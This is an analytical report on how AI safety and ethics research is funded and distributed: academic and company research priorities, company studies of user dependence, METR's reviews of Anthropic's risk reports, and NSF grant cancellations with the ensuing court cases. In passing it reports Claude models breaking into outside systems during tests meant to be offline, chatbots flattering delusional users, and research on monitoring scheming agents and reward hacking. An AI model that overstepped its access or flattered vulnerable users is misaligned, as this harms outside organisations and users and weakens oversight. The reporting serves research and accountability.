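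Commercial interest would explain why companies work on factual errors and offensive replies, which put customers off, and avoid asking whether people use chatbots too much. If it also shaped academic work, a conference with fewer ties to companies should cover different subjects. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the papers of FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and found that information hazards were the most studied harm there too. But a keyword search finds only the subjects on its list. Using a longer list, Silva and Oduro found that ethics papers at FAccT and a similar conference covered governance, accountability and public participation, which machine-learning conferences rarely publish. This supports the commercial explanation, though comparing companies' papers with universities' would test it more directly.

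Harms that develop slowly, such as loss of skill, are harder to identify than violent images, but ease of identification does not explain the ranking of harms in the conference papers. Violent, sexual and illegal content should be the easiest to recognise, yet it came fourth. Information hazards came first, although Chalkidis and Søgaard concede that facts are often contested and hard to check. Ease of identification may still play a smaller role, which would fit Rao and colleagues' finding that people who compile risks tend to miss harms that depend on what users decide to do.

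The explanation with the most evidence is that researchers favor work that produces quick results. Automated metrics appear in 94% of frontier safety papers and 69% of ethics papers, while human studies appear in 1% and 10.5%, respectively. A researcher can test a chatbot on thousands of questions with known answers in a few days, which would help explain why factuality is studied so often. Finding out whether the same chatbot weakens people's reasoning requires recruiting participants and following them for months. Slow access to records would likewise explain the shortage of research on deployed systems. However, the figures would look the same if researchers ran these slower studies but sent them to journals in other fields.

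The last explanation is that academics follow the industry's lead, because the companies have the money, the computers and much of the talent. According to the LessWrong post, five of the nine frontier safety papers in 2019 had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the team's list, which included the big AI companies. In 2026 it was 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available, or 16%, so most of the growth came from researchers with no obvious tie to these organisations. They may still be following the companies, since work on attacking and constraining language models spread after companies released chatbots to the public. Ethics research changed much less. Fairness stayed near 40% of ethics papers and privacy near 22% from 2020 to 2025, so a large part of academic research continued on its own subjects.

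### Why paper counts are a poor guide to money

A harm can be the subject of hundreds of papers and still be poorly funded, because some kinds of research cost much less per paper than others. A doctoral student can test a new fairness formula on a public dataset in a few months, while an audit of call-back rates may need thousands of paired job applications. Suppose a formula costs $20,000 to develop and test, an audit costs $400,000, and each produces one paper. A funder that spends the same amount on each kind of work will get twenty papers about formulas for every paper about call-back rates.

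The LessWrong post traced funding by searching the text of about 2,300 frontier safety papers for the names of funders. Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation, appeared in 120 papers. The next most common philanthropic funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, appeared in ten and eight. These counts don't show how much each funder gave. The search used a list of safety organisations and funders, so it may have missed much of the support from research councils. None of the counts covers funders of the fairness papers, so they can't be used to compare funding between the two fields.

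Papers also lag behind funding. A researcher has to win a grant, hire people, do the work and get it through peer review, which can easily take three years. The 1,213 ethics papers from 2025 partly reflect what funders chose to support in 2022 or earlier. If a government cancelled its fairness grants tomorrow, the number of papers could keep rising for a year or two.

Fewer than one in twenty ethics papers examines a deployed system that is making decisions about real people, and this may be the most useful figure for a funder. A funder who looked only at the 1,778 papers on unfairness could miss this gap and conclude that research on discrimination needs no more money.

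## What do AI companies study, and what do they leave out?

AI companies are in the best position to study chatbots in use, because they run them and keep the records. But most of the research they publish is about models before release.

The fullest comparison of company and university research is Strauss, Moure and colleagues' *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). With the help of a language model, they classed 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research, meaning any work on finding or reducing harm from AI, or on making models more dependable, before or after release.

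AI papers can have dozens of authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company gets half a paper and half of its citations (references from other papers). By this count, the universities produced 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527, but the companies' papers had more citations, 119,845 compared with 78,858. That is an average of 78 per paper for the companies and 22 for the universities. Google DeepMind alone had 69,453 citations, more than the four most-cited universities combined. Company research influences what other researchers work on, though some of the citations probably come from people who used a company's model and cited the paper describing it.

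Companies also gave safety a larger share of their papers, about one in six compared with one in eight at the universities. But their safety papers were mainly about alignment and testing, while universities wrote nearly all the research on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues used two language models to estimate what share of the testing papers dealt in any depth with AI after release, and the estimates ranged from 15% to 35%. Only four papers in the database examined the filters and moderation systems around a model, which often stop harmful answers from reaching users.

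### Papers on high-risk uses

Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words linked to eight areas they consider high-risk. They found 67 company papers (4% of all the companies' generative AI papers) and 217 university papers (6% of all the universities'). The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how many papers the companies would have written if they had covered each area at the universities' rate.

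| Area | University papers | Company papers | Company papers at the universities' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 23 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 23 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 15 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 12 |
| Behaviour, including flattery and persuasion | 16 | 6 | 7 |
| Commercial uses, including hiring and advertising | 16 | 5 | 7 |
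| Disclosure, including audits and standards | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The shortfall is clear for misinformation and medicine, where companies wrote fewer than half the papers they would have written at the universities' rate. (The paper's text gives 57 university papers on medicine instead of 53, which makes little difference.) Companies wrote twice as many papers on accuracy as they would have at that rate, which fits the idea that they study the faults that put customers off. Without accuracy, the 4% and 6% become about 3% and 5%. In the bottom four rows, the two groups hardly differ, and both wrote very few papers. Neither group wrote a paper on addiction to chatbots or on the relationships people form with them.

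Many of the papers in the table are not about harm, because the search would also match a paper on, for example, using a model to summarise hospital notes. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers counted as safety research. By that count, eleven of the most prominent AI institutions in the world produced about 16 papers on the safety of generative AI in medicine in five years.

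The 4% figure covers only part of company research on everyday harm. It leaves out most work on discrimination and privacy, which Strauss and colleagues placed in separate categories. Google DeepMind, for instance, published a good deal on privacy and security. Strauss and colleagues attribute this to the commercial need to sell secure cloud services.

### How far to trust the count

Keyword matching misses papers that use other words. The medical search looked for terms such as "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it could miss an abstract about patients and diagnoses. The search on behaviour included "reward-hacking", where a model exploits loopholes in how its training is scored, which is more a problem for developers than a harm to users.

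Strauss and colleagues also used AI to separate safety research from other research. Filtering for general words such as "risk", "bias" and "testing" roughly halved the dataset, and an OpenAI model then removed about two-thirds of what remained. Their paper names different OpenAI models in different places, which makes the work hard to repeat. The model also had no abstract for 92 of the papers. Silva and Oduro's comparison showed that two classifiers can disagree widely about what counts as safety.

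Some errors in Strauss and colleagues' data favour the companies, and others work against them. The researchers did not collect papers from Meta's own website, so Meta's total is probably too low. They also lack the citation count for a well-known OpenAI paper on training models from human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations. Including it would widen the companies' lead.

Unpublished work is a bigger problem. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. It found that the share about safety had fallen steeply at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI. Readers replied that Anthropic puts many safety posts on a separate site that Finke had not searched, and that the companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. If so, published work can't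 be used to measure the share of a company's effort that goes to safety, and it probably makes that share look too large. Published work is still a fair guide to what the public can learn from the companies.

Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model and the tests they ran on it, so their count would miss any bias tests reported there. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) did examine such documents in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, which covers 186 reports that developers issued when they released models and 248 later sources, most of them written entirely by outsiders. They scored these on seven subjects: bias, harmful content, unequal performance between groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

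Developers' reporting on these subjects was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously. Developers said in interviews that they gave such reporting low priority unless it helped sell the product or a rule required it. Reuel and colleagues used different documents and a different method from Strauss and colleagues, so their agreement on bias is fairly strong evidence. But both teams concentrated on models, and we learn little from either about products like the hiring filter.

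The count by Strauss and colleagues also stops in March 2025, and companies have since published some of their most substantial work on harm to users.

### Why safety work gathers inside the companies

Only the company and the partners it chooses can study a model before release. Anthropic had Mythos, a powerful new class of model, in February 2026 but did not make it generally available until June. During those months, an independent academic could not have tested it without an invitation.

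Companies also have records and computing power on a scale that universities can't match. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, which were supposed to have no internet connection. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company then searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity. Software picked out the 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude read them. The search confirmed four incidents and found no others as serious. An outside team would have needed the transcripts and the money to have a model read millions of them.

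AI companies also attract skilled researchers. Strauss and colleagues note that researchers constantly move between universities and company laboratories. Companies can act on what they learn, too. A professor who finds that a chatbot encourages dependence can publish a paper, while the company that makes the chatbot can retrain it and give every user the new version.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a company that shows how to build AI responsibly raises the standard for the whole industry, and that it has far more influence if its models are among the best. He calls this the "race to the top." As evidence that Anthropic makes real sacrifices, he cites the delayed release of Mythos and filters against biological weapons so strict that they also block legitimate biologists. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who reproduces Amodei's argument in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*,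 agrees that such sacrifices are large, but thinks that other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

The examples show that Anthropic made sacrifices, but not that competitors followed. Amodei says that competitors sometimes win customers by advertising looser biology filters, as one would expect if the race to the top were not working in that area. Most of the examples concern weapons, cyberattacks, national security or regulation. A company could lead the industry in all of these areas without disclosing how its chatbot affects lonely people.

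### What companies have learned about their own users

The strongest evidence that companies can study everyday harm and act on it comes from work on distressed and dependent users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or 15,000 in every 10 million, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. About the same share have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

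OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what good and bad replies look like in such conversations, had clinicians review them, retrained the model and measured its replies again. More than 170 clinicians took part, some writing ideal replies and others rating the model's. OpenAI estimates that in real use, undesired replies to emotionally reliant users fell by about 80% compared with the version of two months earlier. Clinicians also rated 507 replies to difficult conversations of this kind, and judged that the new model gave 42% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, an older model. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because they use different baselines and different kinds of conversation. The clinicians agreed with each other on 71–77% of ratings across the three subjects.

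OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to count. If its detector wrongly flagged one in every thousand users who are not unusually attached to the chatbot, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms among 10 million users. That would be two-thirds of the 15,000 people in the estimate. The article gives no error rate that would let readers check the estimate. The results also describe only what the chatbot wrote, so OpenAI would have to follow users to find out whether they became less dependent.

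OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people who agreed to use it daily, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. OpenAI also analysed over 40 million interactions and found that emotional conversations were uncommon outside a small group of heavy users, according to Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT use*. Engadget points out that the month-long study had no control group. Lonely people may use a chatbot more, so the result does not show that heavy use made anyone lonely. Still, a company that only wanted good publicity would be unlikely to publish a link between heavy use of its product and loneliness.

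*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzes 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025, using a method designed to protect users' privacy. About one conversation in 300 had signs that the user was severely vulnerable. At the same rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 such conversations, and 76,000 with a serious potential to distort the user's view of reality. Software development made up about 40% of the traffic and carried very little of this risk, so an average over all users would understate the risk to the people most exposed.

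A Stanford-led team studied similar harm from outside the companies, using the chat logs of 19 people. Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, reports that the logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and that more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning they flattered or agreed with the user too readily. All 19 people had reported psychological harm from chatbots, so the team could not say how common such harm is. But it could follow the same people through long relationships with a chatbot, and it knew they had come to harm. The analysis of Claude.ai gives a rate for warning signs but cannot show what happened to most users after their conversations. Researchers need both kinds of data, and only the companies can supply a rate for all their users.

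Companies also publish reports on misuse. Strauss and colleagues describe one in which Anthropic documented people using Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of fake social media accounts. They complain that such reports cover users who intend harm but leave out harm from the companies' own commercial choices, such as making a chatbot so engaging that people can't stop using it. OpenAI's later work on emotional reliance partly answers that complaint. The companies have a weaker defence on bias, since Reuel and colleagues found that reporting was declining.

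### Makers who judge their own products

Logs that would show how often a chatbot discriminates, leaks personal data or manipulates people would also be useful to a plaintiff's lawyer. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies have good financial reasons not to study these harms closely, or not to publish what they find. They point to lawsuits against Character.AI, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic attachments to them. They also blame a preoccupation with catastrophic risk, but counting papers cannot distinguish between the two motives.

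A company can also stop publishing. Google DeepMind published far fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, and Strauss and colleagues cite a Financial Times report that it was holding research back for competitive reasons. Competition may not explain the whole drop, because Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Washington also published fewer papers in 2024.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with each major launch, resigned in 2026 and made a similar criticism, saying that the companies were not being nearly careful enough. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz quotes his statement and describes his concerns as mundane, with little to do with human extinction. Robinson's criticism is one person's judgement, but few outsiders could know as much as he does about how those reports were written.

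### An outside check on Anthropic

One remedy is to let outsiders inspect the company's evidence. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has done this several times with Anthropic's risk reports, which assess whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion but judged the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its models were used, which METR thought had too small a sample and answer options that were too coarse. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

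In October METR published a review of a later report's section on misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developers did not intend (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. They thought the report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

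A reader of the public report could not have reached that last conclusion, which is the best argument for outside review with private access. The reviews have also helped indirectly. Anthropic's first search for the cybersecurity incidents missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident, and staff noticed the gap only while assembling material for METR.

A review with much greater access followed in November. Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic could remove non-public information,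 and METR could disclose any removals and whether they mattered to its findings. Scripps News reports that the cuts limited how precisely METR could describe the speed of Anthropic's progress.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but they give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It also needs this access and free use for its own research. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company and announces that a METR team is getting the kind of access employees have. The arrangement still depends on Anthropic's consent.

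METR's reviews reveal little about everyday harms, mainly because of their subject matter. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, so METR's reviews of it don't cover discrimination or emotional dependence. METR's pilot assessment of four companies earlier that year, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, was about AI agents that escape their developers' control. A similar team could examine OpenAI's detector for emotional attachment, read a sample of the flagged conversations and report how many were false alarms.

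### Company money for outside researchers

Companies also pay outsiders to do research. The best-documented example is the AI Safety Fund, which the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, set up with philanthropic partners in late 2023. The fund totals just over $10 million, from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The McGovern Foundation also helped pay for the study by Strauss and colleagues, who are critics of the companies.

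Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, which together received more than $5 million. That is an average of roughly half a million dollars, enough for a large audit of hiring with paired applications. The projects are on other subjects:

| Subject | Projects |
|---|---|
| Biology | AI-driven detection of biological threats; automated tests of biosecurity risks; benchmarks for AI-designed experiments |
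| Cybersecurity | How much AI helps human security staff; attacks on industrial control systems; risks from agents that operate computers |
| AI agents | Monitors for agents that scheme; tests of whether agents can carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm; oversight of networks of agents; how penalties regulate groups of agents |
| Language models in general | The gap between a model's safeguards and what an attacker can make it do |

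The grouping is approximate and based on the projects' titles. Research on cyberattacks may well protect ordinary people too. But no title mentions discrimination, privacy, scams or the effects of chatbots on their users. This follows from the fund's purpose, which is the safety of frontier models.

The fund has also become less independent of the companies that donate to it. The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, ran it until June 2025, when Meridian announced that it was closing. The Forum, the companies' own association, then took over, and it plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks in AI safety and security. If companies shared the cost with a research council, independent reviewers could choose the projects. The fund's calls for proposals covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of agents, and synthetic content, meaning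 AI-made text, images and sound. Someone studying deepfakes could have applied under synthetic content, but no call covered a sociologist who wanted to audit a hiring filter.

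## What did the United States fund, and what did it cancel?

An American sociologist who wanted to audit a hiring filter would probably apply to the National Science Foundation (NSF) for funding. Until 2025 the NSF paid for a modest amount of research on everyday AI harms. In April 2025 it began cancelling grants on misinformation and diversity, more than 400 of them in the first weeks. Courts later made it restore grants at the University of California, but their reasoning helps research on discrimination more than research on misinformation. The NSF is also closing the directorate that funds social scientists, who do much of the research on AI systems already in use.

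### The NSF's record before 2025

The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* gives the best estimate of what the NSF spent from 2018 to 2022. The federation, a policy research group in Washington, searched the awards of the NSF's computer science directorate for terms such as "machine learning" and found about 1,000 grants a year. It drew 100 at random from each year, discarded those that weren't about AI, and sorted the rest by hand using their titles and abstracts.

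Between 10% and 15% of the directorate's AI money went to what the federation calls trustworthy AI. Robustness, which means keeping a system reliable in unfamiliar conditions or under attack, received about 6%. Fairness and interpretability received about 2% each. The share for privacy-preserving methods rose from 0.1% to about 5% according to the analysis's summary, and from under 1% to over 6% according to its body.

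These shares represent very few grants. If 60 of a year's 100 grants were about AI and all were the same size, a 2% share would be about one grant, and the whole rise in privacy research would be three or four grants. The federation warns that its figures are neither exact nor conclusive.

The NSF was then spending nearly $800 million a year on AI research. Two per cent of that is about $16 million, enough for around 30 fairness projects at half a million dollars each. The federation counted only projects that aimed to make models less biased, so it would probably have left out an audit of which job applicants employers call back.

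Programmes devoted to trustworthy AI, including one on fairness that the NSF ran with Amazon, together had about $20 million a year. The NSF also supported TRAILS, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society, which received $20 million in 2023, or $4 million a year over five years. TRAILS brings computer scientists together with scholars of law and society, so its work is closer to post-deployment research than most of the grants in the federation's sample.

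Misinformation had become a larger subject of research. Indicator's *NSF cuts millions in committed support for misinformation research* counts 419 NSF grants from 2015 to 2024 that used the word "misinformation" or "disinformation", compared with 50 in the decade before. The NSF awarded them under presidents of both parties, including 174 during Donald Trump's first presidency and 207 under Joe Biden. Some of the growth reflects applicants using words they think reviewers want to see.

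### From executive orders to form letters

President Trump signed several executive orders on returning to office in January 2025, including one on free speech and what he called federal censorship, and two against "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), a label for policies meant to help under-represented groups. One of the DEI orders required agencies to end "equity-related" grants as far as the law allowed. Later orders required agencies to review their grants with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office that Elon Musk led.

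DOGE officials arrived at the NSF on 14 April, six people told the government technology news site Nextgov/FCW (*NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education*). Four days later the NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, issued a new statement of priorities, which NSF (2025) reproduces with answers to researchers' questions. Projects that benefited only people of a particular race, sex or other protected group no longer fitted the priorities. The NSF would also stop supporting research "with the goal of combating" misinformation, disinformation or "malinformation" (true information spread to do harm) if that research could be used to infringe Americans' right to free speech.

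The NSF sent the letters in the same month, telling universities in standard wording that their awards no longer matched its priorities. Normally, NSF staff who want to end a grant early look for evidence that the researcher has broken its terms, and the researcher can appeal. This time the NSF refused to consider appeals, reasoning that there was nothing to dispute because it had accused nobody of breaking a rule. Panchanathan resigned later that month.

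The NSF did not explain how it had chosen which grants to cancel until July 2026, in court documents that Higher Ed Dive describes. It took its search terms from a 2024 report by Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, who accused the Biden administration of politicising science. The report used hundreds of terms, including "discrimination", "minority", "prejudice", "institutional" and "ally". The NSF added terms related to misinformation but did not list them. It confirmed that it had relied on general criteria and had not assessed each grant individually.

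A clear proposal to test whether a hiring filter disadvantages minority applicants would have to use some of those words. The search also caught projects unrelated to the dispute. Lawyers for the researchers found that the NSF had cancelled a study of leaf diversity and aquatic insects, according to CalMatters' *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump's effort to impose DEI policies* (2026). Indicator found that another cancelled grant was for teaching materials about AI and had the word "misinformation" in its abstract.

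The NSF's written rules are less restrictive of research on discrimination than its search was. Researchers may still study people by race or sex if the question requires it, the aim is not to widen participation in science, and the work fills an important gap in knowledge. An audit of hiring software should meet those conditions. In 2025 the NSF also told applicants, "There is not a list of words" to avoid. That answer concerned new proposals, while the Cruz terms were used to select existing grants, so the two do not necessarily conflict. But applicants who have seen colleagues lose grants over their wording are unlikely to rely on that distinction.

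### Counting the cancelled grants

Two totals for the first weeks are in circulation:

| Source of the total | Grants | Value | Average per grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOGE's website | 402 | $233 million in claimed savings | About $580,000 |
| Spreadsheet that Nextgov/FCW obtained | About 430 | About $328 million | About $760,000 |

The extra 28 grants would account for the $95 million difference only if they averaged $3.4 million each. More likely, the two sums measure different things, such as the full value of the awards and an estimate of unspent money. Neither DOGE nor Nextgov/FCW explains the difference. Still, the NSF clearly cancelled a little over 400 grants in the first weeks.

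It could probably take back less than either total, because researchers had already spent much of the money. For example, a reporter for Indicator searched the NSF's database, found 136 misinformation grants worth $93.9 million that the new policy might affect, and wrote to the lead researcher on each. Twenty-eight replied. From the replies and public posts, the reporter confirmed that the NSF had ended at least 25 grants worth $24.5 million, of which only about $7.5 million could still be recovered.

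Indicator suggests that the true loss was four or five times higher, roughly $30 million, because only about a fifth of the researchers had replied. That figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. If 31% of the money was unspent, as in the confirmed cases, the unspent part of all 136 grants would be about $29 million, so a loss that large would require the NSF to have canceled every one. People who had just lost a grant were also more likely to answer a reporter's email. The spreadsheet listed nearly two dozen projects on disinformation, election security and related subjects, which suggests that Indicator had already found a large share of the cancellations.

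Most of the first 430 or so grants therefore had nothing to do with everyday AI harm. Many supported science education for under-represented students. But some of the misinformation grants were directly relevant. At least two would have developed ways to authenticate images or video, and others on Nextgov/FCW's list covered deepfake detection.

The cancellations continued after April. In September 2025, a federal judge in Washington declined to halt them. By then, the disputed NSF grants were worth more than $1 billion (The Guardian, *Judge allows Trump to cut more than 1bn*, 2025). The case is still open (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *American Association of Physics Teachers v. National Science Foundation*), but it mainly concerns programmes to bring women and under-represented groups into science.

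### The free-speech argument

Combating misinformation requires someone to decide which claims are false. If the government pays researchers to build a tool that detects false claims, and a social media company uses the tool to hide posts, public money has helped to suppress lawful speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to suppress such speech directly. This worry is behind the NSF's policy, which targets research that "advances a preferred narrative about significant matters of public debate".

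The worry has some basis. One cancelled project would have used AI to detect and mitigate false or harmful health information. Officials and scientists have sometimes been wrong about health, so a company could use such a tool to remove posts that later turned out to be accurate.

Researchers deny that their projects did this. Indicator's reporter, who used to work on content moderation, reviewed the confirmed cancellations and found no project that appeared to work with a platform to remove content. Platforms also have a First Amendment right to decide what to show. Lisa Fazio, who lost a grant to study how repetition makes people believe false statements, pointed out that other scientists had reviewed every cancelled project and that the NSF had judged that each one served the country's needs.

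Several of the cancelled projects should have appealed to people who worry about censorship. One tested fact-checkers for bias. Another studied how ordinary users reply to hateful or false posts. A third would have helped monitor restrictions on internet freedom abroad.

The researchers have the stronger argument, mainly because of how the NSF applied its policy. A rule about what research "could be used" for can cover almost any study of persuasion, and the NSF did not examine each project for that risk. It could have denied funding only to projects that help platforms or officials take down lawful posts. Shweta Jain lost a grant for work on proof of origin for images and videos, though a tool that records where a video came from doesn't favor any side in a public debate. Such work might protect people such as families who receive fake videos or cloned voices.

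### *Thakur v. Trump*

Six University of California researchers brought the most successful challenge, suing in June 2025 on behalf of colleagues across the university's ten campuses. Within three weeks Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case. It required the NSF, the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Endowment for the Humanities to restore the grants. A second injunction in September covered the departments of defence and transportation and the National Institutes of Health.

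Lin divided the researchers into two overlapping classes, and the court of appeals for the western states treated them differently on 26 May 2026, in the Ninth Circuit's *Thakur v. Trump* (2026):

| Class | Which grants it covers | Legal claim | Result in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEI Termination Class | Grants that agencies ended under the two executive orders on DEI | The agencies punished a viewpoint, against the First Amendment | Kept its injunction |
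| Form Termination Class | Grants that agencies ended by form letter, with no reason specific to the grant | The agencies acted arbitrarily, against the Administrative Procedure Act | Lost its injunction |

The DEI Termination Class won because the agencies had left the grant programmes in place and cancelled individual grants for the views they seemed to express. The government may start a grant programme, close it, or define it narrowly, even if its choices reflect political preferences, but once it runs a programme it may not single out recipients to suppress views it dislikes. The judges also held that DEI is a perspective and not a neutral topic, since the term implies that excluding disadvantaged groups is wrong.

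The government asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the Justice Department argued that agencies awarding competitive grants always weigh the viewpoints that projects advance. It said the NSF must prefer some aims to others because it funds about 10,000 of 50,000 proposals a year. It added that President Biden had favoured grants that advanced racial equity, and that new presidents often end grants that no longer fit their priorities. The department also relied on a 1991 decision that let the government fund family-planning clinics on condition that they did not promote abortion.

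The Ninth Circuit had already answered the last point. The family-planning restriction set the limits of a whole programme, but the agencies in *Thakur* had not changed any programme's limits, and the judges rejected the government's attempt to treat each grant as a separate programme. The equity argument is harder to dismiss, because reviewers under Biden probably did favour some viewpoints. But cancelling an existing grant can destroy half-finished work, which withholding a new one does not. The loss of three transport research grants led by a professor at the university's Davis campus caused 77 researchers to abandon 79 projects, according to CalMatters' *White House admits it used keywords to kill billions worth of California* (2026).

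On 16 November 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal, and no justice gave a reason or recorded a dissent. The Ninth Circuit's ruling therefore stands, but the Supreme Court has not endorsed it, and courts elsewhere in the country don't have to follow it.

The Form Termination Class lost over which court could hear its claim. The Tucker Act usually requires anyone suing the federal government over a contract to go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can generally award money but cannot order an agency to restore a grant. In August 2025, the Supreme Court decided in a health research case that lawsuits to reinstate grants are essentially contract claims. The Ninth Circuit followed that decision without ruling on whether the form letters were lawful.

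The ruling may leave some researchers without a court that can hear their claims. Judge Morgan Christen, who agreed with the ruling, noted that the Court of Federal Claims may be unable to hear them either, because a federal grant is an agreement between the agency and the university, and the researcher is not a party to it. The university might have to sue on the researchers' behalf.

### What the ruling means for misinformation grants

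The Ninth Circuit did not mention misinformation, so the effect of its decision on misinformation grants must be inferred. The DEI Termination Class covers only grants that agencies ended under the two DEI orders, and the NSF based its misinformation policy on the free-speech order. A cancelled study of deepfakes would therefore belong to the class that lost, unless the NSF had also cancelled it for DEI-related reasons.

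The reasoning that protected the DEI grants might still extend to misinformation. A lawyer for the researchers could point out that the NSF withdrew only from research "with the goal of combating" misinformation. The NSF also complained that such work advanced a preferred narrative, which sounds like an objection to a viewpoint. In July 2026 it admitted that it had selected the California grants because they "expressed, or were presumed to express, viewpoints disfavored by the Administration", according to *Thakur v. Trump* (2025, since updated), a timeline by the researchers' lawyers at Farella Braun + Martel.

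The government could argue that misinformation is a subject, like volcanoes or childcare, and that agencies may stop funding a subject. That argument would be stronger if the NSF had closed a misinformation programme. Instead, it cancelled individual grants across psychology, cybersecurity, education and data science, which looks more like the pattern that the Ninth Circuit condemned. No appeal court has ruled on the point, so neither side is certain to win.

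Researchers with misinformation grants in California had some protection from September 2026, when the NSF and four other agencies agreed not to cancel either class's grants again while the Supreme Court considered the case. That agreement ended with the Court's refusal in November. The researchers have asked Lin for a final judgment that the agencies violated the Constitution. The parties had paused that request until the Supreme Court acted, so it can now go ahead.

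Another ruling may be more useful outside California. In July 2026 Judge Indira Talwani in Boston decided a lawsuit by Democratic-led states over the clause in federal rules that lets agencies end an award that "no longer effectuates" their priorities. She held that agencies can apply the clause only to priorities that recipients knew about before the award (Larson, *States win suit over Trump administration termination of grants*). Her reading would protect a misinformation grant from 2022 against priorities set later, whether or not its subject counts as a viewpoint. But the states brought the case over their own funding, and it is unclear how far the judgment helps a professor whose university holds an NSF grant.

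Three professors at California State University, a separate system, sued the NSF at the end of October 2026 over cancelled grants for climate education and teacher training (Blake, 2026, *CSU System Researchers Sue Trump Administration Over Grant Cancellations*). They want the court to stop the NSF from cancelling other grants for political reasons. If they succeed, the order could cover more subjects than the ruling in *Thakur*.

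### Congress, the budget and the social sciences

Congress protected the NSF's total budget better than it protected particular subjects. For 2026 the administration asked for about $3.9 billion, less than half the previous year's budget. Congress appropriated $8.75 billion, a cut of around 3%, but funding for the social sciences has fallen by about 40% since 2024.

Grants can differ from the budget partly because an appropriation only permits spending. In the *Thakur* filings, the NSF and four other agencies admitted that they had ended grants funded by Congress and had not moved the money to other grant programmes. The researchers argue that this violates the separation of powers, because the Constitution gives Congress control of spending.

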